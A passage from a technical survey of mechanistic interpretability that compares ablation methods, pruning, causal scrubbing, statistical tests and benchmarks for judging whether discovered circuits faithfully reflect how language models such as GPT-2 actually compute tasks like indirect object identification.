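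Training a model to work through a few edges may change how it works. Senthil Kumar's training compares only the outputs, so the adapter could produce the same answers through a different mechanism. The condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. It also predicted the original's mistakes better than an ordinary circuit with the same number of edges in 10 of the 11 combinations where he could compare them. These results show that the circuit closely matches the original's outputs, but they can't establish that both use the same mechanism.

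The parts that remain give somewhat better evidence. An ordinary circuit from the unmodified model typically contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, whereas a random set of the same size contained 8% of them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, condensation kept 24 heads, 17 of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. An ordinary circuit of similar accuracy contained 25 of the 26, but also 36 others. Condensation kept all three main name movers and dropped three of the eight backups, so it found a sufficient part of the known mechanism but lost some of what makes it complete.

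The most revealing test changed the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers about which name to avoid. This change should reverse the model's answer if the model follows the published algorithm through these edges. The answer reversed on 93% of prompts in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in an ordinary circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit therefore follows the published explanation more closely than GPT-2 does. Retraining seems to have kept the main mechanism and reduced the influence of other routes. A researcher who studied only the condensed circuit would think GPT-2 solves IOI more simply than it does.

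Retraining also affected the model outside the task. Perplexity on a separate collection of Wikipedia articles rose by a median of 9%, even though every accepted round passed the check on general ability. Condensation can therefore suggest a mechanism to look for in the original model, but the same interventions still have to confirm it there.

### Ordinary pruning and narrow models

Engineers have long pruned networks, removing weights so that they take less compute to run. If pruning also simplified a model's circuits, researchers could get simpler circuits with little extra work. In *On the Creation of Narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) explored pruning a general model into a narrow one that keeps only the skills someone needs. They found that pruning could work better than training a small model to imitate the large one. But skills were often spread over parts that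 other skills also used, so they couldn't remove one skill's parts without affecting others. They also tried extra training that moves the wanted skill into parts that pruning can keep, while the model unlearns other skills.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether compression simplifies circuits in vision transformers, which classify images, so the result may not carry over to language models. In the main experiments, Zhang pruned DeiT-III by 70% or 90% and then retrained it to recover accuracy. Most used Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and input activation. Zhang then learned masks for 100 image classes, such as alligators, and trimmed the circuits so that each reproduced its own model's decisions equally well.

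| Model | Circuit's share of all nodes | Share of remaining weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70% pruned | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90% pruned | 15.8% | 24.9% |

The pruned models' circuits contain about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense model's, but only because pruning removed weights throughout the models. For example, the circuits in the model pruned by 70% use 24.2% of its remaining weights, or 7.3% of the original number, compared with 22.8% in the dense model. The pruned models' circuits are slightly larger when counted in nodes. Retraining the dense model without pruning added 0.24 percentage points, and pruning by 70% added another 0.58.

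Mean ablation may exaggerate how much larger the pruned models' circuits are. When Zhang ablated a random 10% of the nodes, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models pruned by 70% kept about half, and those pruned by 90% kept almost none. A fragile model needs more nodes left intact to stay accurate, even if its computation is no more complicated. When Zhang used activations from other images as replacements, one version of the 90% pruned model no longer had clearly larger circuits, but no test showed that pruning had made circuits smaller.

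The circuits contained much of what each type of image depended on. Zhang pruned a model by 70% without retraining it, then restored only the removed weights inside one class's original circuit. Across all classes, this undid 93% of the total damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. But the circuits overlapped, with about 2.7% of the dense model's nodes appearing in at least 90% of its circuits, roughly 14 times as many as chance would produce. Such shared nodes would make it hard to remove one skill without harming others.

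Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise the computation around few connections, while ordinary pruning removes weights after dense training has already organised the computation. Senthil Kumar's results are consistent with this, since cutting a model to a very small circuit in one step failed even with training afterwards. The results also suggest that pruning can help when it is gradual and targets one task.

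Compression didn't make sparse autoencoder latents clearer either. Zhang trained autoencoders on the last layer of each model and measured how well the most active latents distinguished one type of image from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.687 for the dense model, 0.673 after retraining without pruning, and 0.661 after pruning by 70% and retraining. About half of the decline came from retraining. In a second vision model, retraining alone improved the latents, but pruning made them worse there too.

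## What tests of sufficiency and necessity measure

The choice of ablation determines which information the rest of the model still supplies and which the circuit has to supply itself. It can therefore change a result, as it did for one of Zhang's pruned vision models.

### What each ablation removes

The variable-type task shows the difference. In the version described earlier, the variable is always called `current`. In another version, the two prompts in a pair use the same variable name, but the name varies between pairs, for example `items = set()` and `items = ""` in one pair and `words = set()` and `words = ""` in another.

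Suppose a model has three nodes for this task. The type node outputs 1 for a set and −1 for a string. The name node outputs 3 for `items` and 7 for `words`. The constant node outputs 5 on every prompt in the task, though not on other text. On the prompt with `items = set()`, the nodes would output these values:

| Source of the replacement | Type node | Name node | Constant node |
|---|---|---|---|
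| No ablation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over general text | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average over the task's prompts | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Random prompt from the task | 1 or −1 | 3 or 7 | 5 |
| The other prompt in the pair | −1 | 3 | 5 |

If the task depends on all three nodes, a circuit must contain all of them to pass a test that uses zero ablation or replaces omitted nodes with their averages over general text, the method Gao and colleagues use. The circuit can omit the constant node and still pass if the replacements come from the task's own prompts. With patching between paired prompts, it can also omit the name node.

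Gao and colleagues point out that patching would completely miss the part of their circuit that copies the variable's name. In early experiments, they got good scores much more easily with patching, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

A narrower test can be valid. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation for those who want only the mechanism that determines which name it is.

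Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a model with a known circuit, the Tracr model that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries the tokens' positions. Positions don't vary between prompts, so the circuit needs this edge under zero ablation but not under resampling. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit when they tested ACDC and two other search methods. All three methods used resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues reran the tests with all three methods removing edges, and counted only the edges needed under resampling as correct. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

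### How far the IOI score moves

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the details of the test and measured the same circuit again:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resampling instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions in the circuit's definition | Lower |
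| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |

With edge ablation at specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this form of ablation best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

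Scores also vary widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reach tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can arise when the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. An average near 100% can therefore include some prompts where the circuit's logit difference is much too large and others where the circuit fails, so Miller and colleagues advise checking the worst cases too.

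Circuits of latents can also have faithfulness scores far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a Pythia-70M circuit that handles one type of ambiguous sentence, and 0.07 for a Gemma circuit that handles another. Lowering the threshold for including latents brought the scores closer to 1, but slowly and unevenly.

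Some choices about how to test a circuit follow from its definition. If the circuit is defined by edges, the test should ablate edges, and if it is defined at particular token positions, the test should take those positions into account. For the other choices, Miller and colleagues often see no clearly correct option. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of settings, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

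### Causal scrubbing and the case for mean ablation

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2022, called causal scrubbing. It tests researchers' explanation of what the nodes mean, as well as their choice of nodes. As Gao and colleagues summarise it, there are two requirements:

- **Values with the same meaning must be interchangeable.** Suppose researchers claim that a neuron only records whether a string opened with a double quote. If it outputs 0.8 on one such prompt and 1.4 on another, swapping the two values should not affect performance.
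- **Irrelevant nodes must tolerate any value they normally take.** Researchers replace each node outside the circuit with values it had on ordinary text, and the circuit should still work.

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. Their binarisation experiments suggest that some circuits meet the first requirement, but others depend on how strongly a node is active. In early experiments, even the second requirement alone was much harder to meet than the mean ablation test.

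Suppose 100 irrelevant nodes each output 1 or −1 at random and add a tenth of their output to the logit difference, while the circuit contributes 2. With mean ablation, the irrelevant nodes contribute nothing and the loss is 0.13. With random values, they typically shift the logit difference by about 1 in either direction, which raises the average loss to about 0.18, so the same circuit misses the target of 0.15.

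Causal scrubbing can also require too much computation, because it treats every path through the model separately. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it. That gives 26 routes per layer and 26¹² paths in total, or about 10¹⁷.

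Chan and colleagues object to mean ablation because it can put a model into states it never normally reaches, change its performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model depends on. Gao and colleagues reply that unusual states matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, in which case those states should hurt performance much more often than they help. They argue that unpredictable effects should also make circuits look worse on average. To address the objection about removed variation, they also check that ablating the circuit itself destroys the model's performance.

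This defence is more convincing for a circuit chosen in advance than for one found by optimising a mask. Even if most unusual states hurt performance, the optimiser searches for the exceptions, and Gao and colleagues' tuner repeats the search 256 times. Averages can also make the task easier by removing noise, as in the 100-node example. The IOI results fit this explanation, since the circuit scored higher with averages than with resampling, and higher still when the averages came from more prompts.

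The necessity check only partly answers the third objection. It shows that the model depends on something in the circuit, but the model may also depend on other things. Gao and colleagues accept that the check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Mean ablation is still informative. If every node outside the circuit outputs a constant, all the information that distinguishes one prompt from another must go through the circuit. A circuit that passes this test can therefore do the task, although it might not work when the rest of the model behaves normally. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence will ultimately require some form of causal scrubbing.

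### How a circuit can pass both tests and omit a backup

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván describe a toy model whose task has two steps. Node A does the first. Node B1 does the second and suppresses a backup, B2, which takes over if B1 is ablated. They give half the score for completing one step, but suppose instead that the model gets the answer right only if it completes both:

| Nodes left active | Performance |
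|---|---|
| A, B1 and B2 (the full model) | 1 |
| A and B1 (the circuit) | 1 |
| B2 (the model without the circuit) | 0 |
| A and B2 (the model without B1) | 1 |
| A (the circuit without B1) | 0 |

The circuit is sufficient because A and B1 can do the task alone, and necessary because the model fails without them. But the model fails only because it has lost A, which has no backup. Researchers can find B1's backup, B2, by removing B1 from both the circuit and the model, as Wang and colleagues do in their completeness test. Niels and Iván say there are arguments for and against requiring a circuit to include backups.

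Their second example shows that a test's result can depend on what counts as one node. Node A solves the task alone, while two other nodes always output 1 and −1, which cancel. Each of these two looks essential when zero ablation removes only that node, as with the cancelling contributions in Turner and colleagues' tiny transformer. Removing the pair as a single node changes nothing. Resampling would also show that neither is needed, because it replaces each constant with itself.

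### Statistical tests of known circuits

A score of 87% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposed three strict tests.

The equivalence test compares the scores of the circuit and the full model on each prompt. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher about half the time. A circuit fails if the share of prompts on which it scores higher than the model is reliably below 40% or above 60%. The test does not account for the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 3.55 whenever the model scores 3.56 would fail, while one that scores 3 points above the model on half the prompts and 3 points below it on the rest would pass.

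The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. The program repeatedly shuffles the full model's scores across prompts to see how strong a relationship could arise by chance. If the relationship between the unshuffled scores is stronger than in at least 95% of the shuffles, the remaining model still contains information about the task, and the circuit fails the test.

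The minimality test removes one edge of the circuit at a time. For comparison, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit, assume that these do nothing useful, and remove single edges from them. Each edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than 90% of these comparison edges. If the results show that any edge falls short, the circuit isn't minimal.

They applied the tests to two compiled Tracr circuits and four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained models:

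| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next argument in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a date range with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI circuit beat the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three circuits from trained models beat it on 3% to 10%. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or half of the date circuit's, barely changed how closely either circuit matched the model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* lists the documentation circuit as minimal in its main results, but reports in an appendix that the circuit failed the minimality test, with fewer than half of its edges clearly more important than the comparison edges.

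The induction circuit did best of the four, but it comes from a small two-layer model without MLPs. Passing the independence test means only that the test found no relationship, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the test misses a real one.

In easier tests, the IOI and date circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is not very surprising, because even a random circuit that large can easily omit something essential. If a task needs 20 particular edges and each has a 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit will include all 20 only 12% of the time.

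Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But with resampling, ablating the IOI or date circuit changed performance more than ablating the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit isn't enough to evaluate it, especially with resampling.

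### Scoring circuits of many sizes

Comparing two search methods at one circuit size can be misleading because faithfulness depends on size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

The benchmark plots the faithfulness score f against the share k of edges kept, and calculates two areas:

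$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\, dk$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly, even if they favour it more than the full model does. CMD (circuit-model distance) is zero when every circuit matches the full model. If a method's circuits score 1.2 at every size, where the full model scores 1, its CPR is 1.2 and its CMD is 0.2. CMD is therefore the better measure for explaining how the model behaves, including the parts of the model that work against the right answer.

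These are some of the CMD results from the benchmark's launch in April 2025, where lower is better and a dash means that the method was too expensive to run:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Testing each edge exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
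| The same, with mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across tasks and models. The leaderboard is open to new methods, so the ranking may have changed since the launch. All scores use replacements from a paired prompt, which gave an advantage to methods that searched with the same replacements. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for example, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 when it searched with paired prompts and 0.28 when it searched with averages (lower is better).

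The benchmark is less useful for comparing minimal circuits, because it gives small circuits very little weight. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges cover only a hundredth of the horizontal axis. A method whose circuits all scored 0 up to 1% of edges and 1 from 2% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.01, as good as the best result for IOI in Qwen. The benchmark's results therefore don't contradict those of Bhaskar and colleagues, who found a clear advantage for learned masks with only 3.4% of edges left.

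Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform IOI through a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked the correct edges above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Integrated gradients over activations scored 0.81. Testing each edge exactly scored 0.28, although it had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small. These results come from different models, but they suggest that a method that reproduces outputs well may not find the right edges.

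A separate part of the benchmark tests whether features represent particular concepts. It swaps a feature's value between two prompts and checks whether the answer changes as predicted, which resembles the first requirement of causal scrubbing. Latents aren't automatically better units for this kind of test than entries of the residual stream. On easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, with a mask selecting the features in both cases, swaps meant to change the answer worked 82% of the time with entries of the residual stream and 70% with latents, averaged over layers.

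### The tests compared

| Test | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation outside the circuit | The circuit can do the task without input from the rest of the model | Whether the model does the task the same way |
| Mean ablation outside the circuit | All information that varies between prompts passes through the circuit | Whether the circuit works during the model's normal activity |
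| Resampling from the task's prompts | The circuit works with realistic values elsewhere | How the model handles what all the prompts share |
| Patching between paired prompts | The circuit carries what differs within each pair | How the model handles what the pair shares, such as a variable's name |
| Ablating the circuit | The model needs at least part of the circuit | Which part it needs, and whether other parts have backups |
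| Causal scrubbing | The claims about what each node means hold on the tested text | Whether the claims are detailed enough to be useful |
| Equivalence | The circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often | How large the differences are |
| Independence | The test finds no link between the remainder's performance and the model's | Whether there is a link too weak to detect |
| Minimality, one edge at a time | No single edge is clearly unnecessary | Whether a group of edges is unnecessary, or a different circuit is smaller |
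| A low CMD on MIB | A method's circuits match the model's performance at most sizes | Whether its smallest circuits work |

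## When pruning finds a circuit the model does not use

A circuit can be sufficient for a task even if the full model solves it another way. Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* gives several clear examples. Drori replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues, then compared the activations inside the circuits with those of the unpruned models.

### Three tasks in plain English

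Drori trained the small story models described earlier on 2 billion tokens of text. One is dense, and the three sparse ones keep between one weight in 64 and one in 500. The tasks were to predict the last word or punctuation mark of a sentence:

| Task | Example | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when mia was at the park, she" | Whether the name is male or female |
| Simplified IOI | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | Whether the first name is male or female |
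| Question marks | "why do you want that key?" | Whether the sentence is a question |

The first two tasks use five male and five female names. For the question mark task, Drori kept only sentences the dense model already did well on.

The sparse models' circuits were usually smaller, and they looked easy to read. In the circuit for question marks, an attention channel is positive on words such as "why" and "do" and negative on pronouns, and the head gives earlier tokens more weight. Suppose the head gives 60% of its attention to the first of two words and 40% to the second, and the channel is 1 for "do" and −1 for "you". Then "do you" produces 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while "you do" produces −0.2, so the sign shows whether the sentence is a question. But Drori measured these activations in the pruned model, so they don't show that the full model detects questions this way.

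Drori also set omitted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits in nearly every comparison, although a commenter said they generally found the opposite.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori tested whether pruning could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do by changing the answers in the pronoun task. The right next word became "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Neither makes sense after "when leo went to the woods,". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the required word. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

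This behaviour would not have helped the model predict stories, so the mask must have created it. The mask is itself trained on the task, and there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from a model with 10,000. The circuit probably uses the model's existing representation of whether a name is male or female, but the path from that information to "is" and "when" comes from the choice of which nodes to remove.

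Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed three times as many nodes. But a researcher can't tell from this whether a particular 30-node circuit is genuine, because some real tasks also need 30 nodes. Pruning the same model on a nonsense version of each task would at least give the researcher a size to compare the circuit with.

### Masks and autoencoders on random models

Masks can even produce useful behaviour from an untrained model. Drori cites two earlier studies in which masks made models with random weights perform well on vision tasks. To see how this can happen, suppose a neuron receives the same signal through four inputs with random weights of 0.7, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. A mask that keeps only 0.7 and 0.3 multiplies the signal by 1, while one that keeps only 0.9 and −0.4 multiplies it by 0.5. With 10 random weights, one of the 1,024 combinations will usually come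 close to the value needed for a task.

A mask's success on random weights doesn't show that circuits in trained models are false. As one commenter objected, anyone who searches enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but this doesn't make real screws uninformative. The mask's success does mean that good performance alone is weak evidence that a model uses a circuit, so researchers should check how well the same search does on random weights. Cao and colleagues' masks passed this check, since they did far better on the trained BERT than on the fully reset one.

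Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that latents from transformers with random weights scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as latents from trained ones. A latent can therefore look meaningful without reflecting anything the model learned, perhaps because text has structure that survives random processing. Farnik and colleagues' Jacobian autoencoders partly address this, because the connections between their latents were much sparser in a trained model than in a random one. The effects of latents on one another may therefore be better evidence of learning than their readability.

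### An attention pattern the circuit lacks

In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key channels, so in the circuit the head gives every token the same weight.

The circuit still works because its value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. If a prompt has eight tokens and the channel is 8 at the name and 0 elsewhere, the average is 1, all of it from the name. The head therefore passes on only the name's gender even though it attends to every token. Drori says the original model could not use this shortcut, so the circuit leaves out a crucial part of what that model does. In a sentence with one male and one female name, the circuit would mix the two genders, while the original attention pattern might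 keep them separate.

Gao and colleagues test whether a circuit is necessary by ablating it in the full model, but this test might not reveal the problem. The full model probably depends on those value channels too, so ablating them would lower its performance and the circuit would pass. The missing part shows up only when someone compares the two attention patterns.

### Nodes that change their role

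Drori also found three nodes whose activations meant something different after pruning:

- **A name node in an IOI circuit.** It is negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the original.
- **An attention output in another IOI circuit.** In the pruned model, its value at the last token depends on whether the first name is female, and it lowers the logit of "him" when it is. In the original, its value there doesn't depend on the first name.
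- **An attention or MLP signal for questions.** An MLP output is negative on questions and near zero elsewhere in the pruned model. In the original, its value at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.

The name node is the mildest case. If it is near zero for female names in both models, then both have higher values for male names, and pruning has only shifted the values. The other two cases are more serious because, in the original model, those nodes don't carry the information the circuit uses them for.

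A node can change in this way because its inputs change. Suppose a node adds two inputs. One is 1 for female names and −1 for male names, and the other has the opposite signs. In the full model, the two inputs cancel and the node always outputs 0. If the mask removes the second input, the node becomes a gender detector.

Ordinary compression can have a similar effect. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, chosen by magnitude. All 26 heads of the IOI circuit remained, but the name movers' contributions changed sign, and the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. Finding the same heads before and after pruning therefore doesn't show that they do the same thing. The change was visible in the model's wrong answers in Faumi's experiment, but Drori's circuits give the right answers, so it is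 visible only in their activations.

### Two rules that fit the same prompts

For simplified IOI, Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names have opposite genders. Two rules solve all of these prompts. One matches the pronoun to the first name, and the other chooses the opposite of the second name's gender. They give different answers only when both names have the same gender:

| First name | Second name | Right answer | Match the first name | Opposite of the second |
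|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The full model, a sparse model with 3,072 residual channels, gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts. Drori concludes that the model must match the pronoun to the first name.

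Drori then pruned it 100 times, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data. Of these runs, 77 met the loss target of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they implemented only the rule about the second name. Others did much better, so two runs with the same settings could produce circuits that behave completely differently on new prompts.

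Part of the problem is the choice of prompts, since no test on opposite-gender prompts can distinguish the two rules. Adding same-gender prompts would have excluded the wrong rule, but a researcher can do this only after thinking of that rule, and cannot tell from the low loss that it exists.

Alternatively, the full model may use both rules but rely mostly on the first name, which would fit its slightly lower score on same-gender prompts. The mask would then have isolated a minor part of the real mechanism instead of creating a new one. Either way, the circuit describes the model badly, because it nearly always fails on same-gender prompts and the model usually succeeds on them.

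### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

A transformer applies layer normalisation before the final matrix that produces the logits, dividing the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Pruning removes most of what the model writes to the stream, so the divisor shrinks and whatever remains gets larger.

Suppose eight nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, and the logit difference equals their total after normalisation:

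| Nodes kept | Total signal | Divisor | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8, in the full model | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 1, with the full model's divisor | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

With ordinary pruning, one node seems to be enough, but the circuit needs all eight nodes to meet a target of 0.15 when it uses the full model's divisor. The scale that Gao and colleagues fit to the logits after pruning can also make up for a weak signal.

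To test this explanation, Drori ran the original model on each batch of prompts, saved its divisors and used them in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as expected if the amplification had been making up for missing nodes.

Freezing the divisors made the circuits generalise better to same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the one with 1,024. This result surprised Drori, who still considers it right in principle to freeze them. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, then used them for all 100 runs. Lucky settings for one model and unlucky ones for the other could therefore explain the difference. A commenter suggested repeating the experiment on models trained without layer normalisation, which have no such divisors.

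### What this means for sparse training

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but that the results provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. A model could have simple circuits even if a particular search fails to find them. However, Gao and colleagues' main evidence that sparse models have smaller circuits comes from the same kind of search. Drori therefore proposes finding a better measure of whether a circuit reflects the model's mechanism, optimising for it during pruning, and then comparing sparse and dense models again.

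Such a measure is hard to find. Drori tried ranking the nodes in the full model by how much the loss rose when each was ablated, then counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored badly, but the missing nodes were often active on nearly everything and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they mainly keep other activations in their normal range, much as a constant would, so leaving them out may not be a serious mistake.

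The findings also don't transfer directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who used larger models and mean ablation. Drori later thought that mean ablation might have given more accurate circuits, though they would have had about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Gao and colleagues also used their bracket circuit to predict two kinds of mistake by the full model, which probably wouldn't have worked if the model didn't use that circuit. They studied two other circuits closely but don't have this evidence for them, and they used most of their 20 tasks only to compare circuit sizes.

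Gao and colleagues don't appear to have published a detailed reply. They had described the circuits in their original paper as "by no means maximally faithful". But Drori's nonsense circuit weakens their defence of mean ablation, because it shows that an optimiser can find unusual states that help, at least with zero ablation.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* studies single weights without pruning, so a pruning mask can't create the roles it describes for them. Its results support sparse training, but they don't show that any of the pruned circuits are correct.

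### Do attribution graphs have the same problem?

Drori expected attribution graphs to be more accurate than learned masks, because the program that prunes them doesn't search for the lowest loss on a task. Drori called for someone to check this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a problem that arises before pruning, when researchers train the transcoder that replaces the MLP layers.

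Suppose a model computes B from A in layer 1 and C from B in layer 2. A single latent in a cross-layer transcoder could detect A and write both B and C. The final output would be right, but the graph would show C coming directly from A instead of through B. Penalties for active latents encourage this shortcut because it uses one latent instead of two.

The study demonstrated such rewriting in a small model of logical operations whose true circuit was known. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In some cases, cross-layer and ordinary transcoders produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. At least one explanation must have been misleading, but the disagreement does not show which. Pruning without a learned mask therefore avoids one cause of false circuits, but not all.

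### Ablating the rest in many combinations

In response to Drori's post, a developer of parameter decomposition reported similar problems when pruning graphs of weight components. Ablating many nodes in a large graph can make the few remaining nodes produce almost any result, because the ablation can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel. The developer suggested ablating many different combinations of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of always ablating all of them.

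Suppose the circuit contributes 2 to the logit difference, while two nodes outside it, A and B, contribute 3 and −3:

| Active outside the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2 |
| Neither | 2 |
| A only | 5 |
| B only | −1 |

The usual test ablates nodes A and B together and detects no problem. Leaving only B active reverses the answer, which shows that the output depends on both nodes and that their effects had cancelled.

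One way to find such combinations is to ablate the outside nodes by random amounts. If A and B each keep a random share of their activation between 0 and 1, the answer is wrong about once in 18 attempts. With hundreds of nodes, harmful combinations can be much rarer. An adversarial search instead uses gradients to look for the combination that does the most damage.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) uses both methods in VPD, which adds the adversarial search to its predecessor's random ablations. Either method can turn a component down further when its importance rating on an input is lower, and the output should stay the same. Under this rule, A and B would both count as important, even though removing them together changes nothing.

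They applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. On average, it rated 205 of about 10,000 active components as important at each token. They then measured how far an adversarial search could push the output from the original model's by changing only the strength of the other components:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
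| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gave a divergence of about 67. The selected components therefore withstand a short search but not a long one.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance isn't necessarily desirable, because a strong enough search can break even a correct circuit by exploiting noise. In the earlier example, a circuit contributes 2 while 100 irrelevant nodes each add or subtract 0.1 at random. On any one prompt, a search could ablate the roughly 50 nodes that happen to add 0.1, leaving a total of about 2 − 5 = −3. To prevent this, VPD's adversarial search must use the same ablations across a whole batch of prompts. A node that adds 0.1 on one prompt may subtract it on another, so the noise mostly averages out. It remains unclear how strong a search a correct circuit should survive.

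The team found adversarial ablation important for deciding which components belong in their attribution graphs, and their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says this casts some doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks. The paper itself makes a stronger claim about learned masks, that earlier ones are very unlikely to survive adversarial ablation. This is a prediction rather than a test result, and running an adversarial search on the circuits published by Gao and colleagues would check it directly.

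Adversarial ablation also can't find every omission. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and the circuit contains only one, no ablation of the other copy will change the answer. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tested whether parameter decomposition misses such copies. In a toy model with built-in redundancy, it missed many attention components. A decomposition for Python code that uses numpy and pandas seemed to include everything relevant, but one for CSS, which styles web pages, showed preliminary signs of missing some redundant mechanisms.

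## Whether a task has one minimal circuit

A task may have several minimal circuits, although papers often refer to "the IOI circuit" as if GPT-2 small had exactly one. Earlier results showed that a mask keeps only one of two redundant copies and that different random seeds can lead to different circuits. Such differences might only reflect imperfect searches, but even an exhaustive search could find several equally small and equally faithful circuits.

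### Two copies joined by OR

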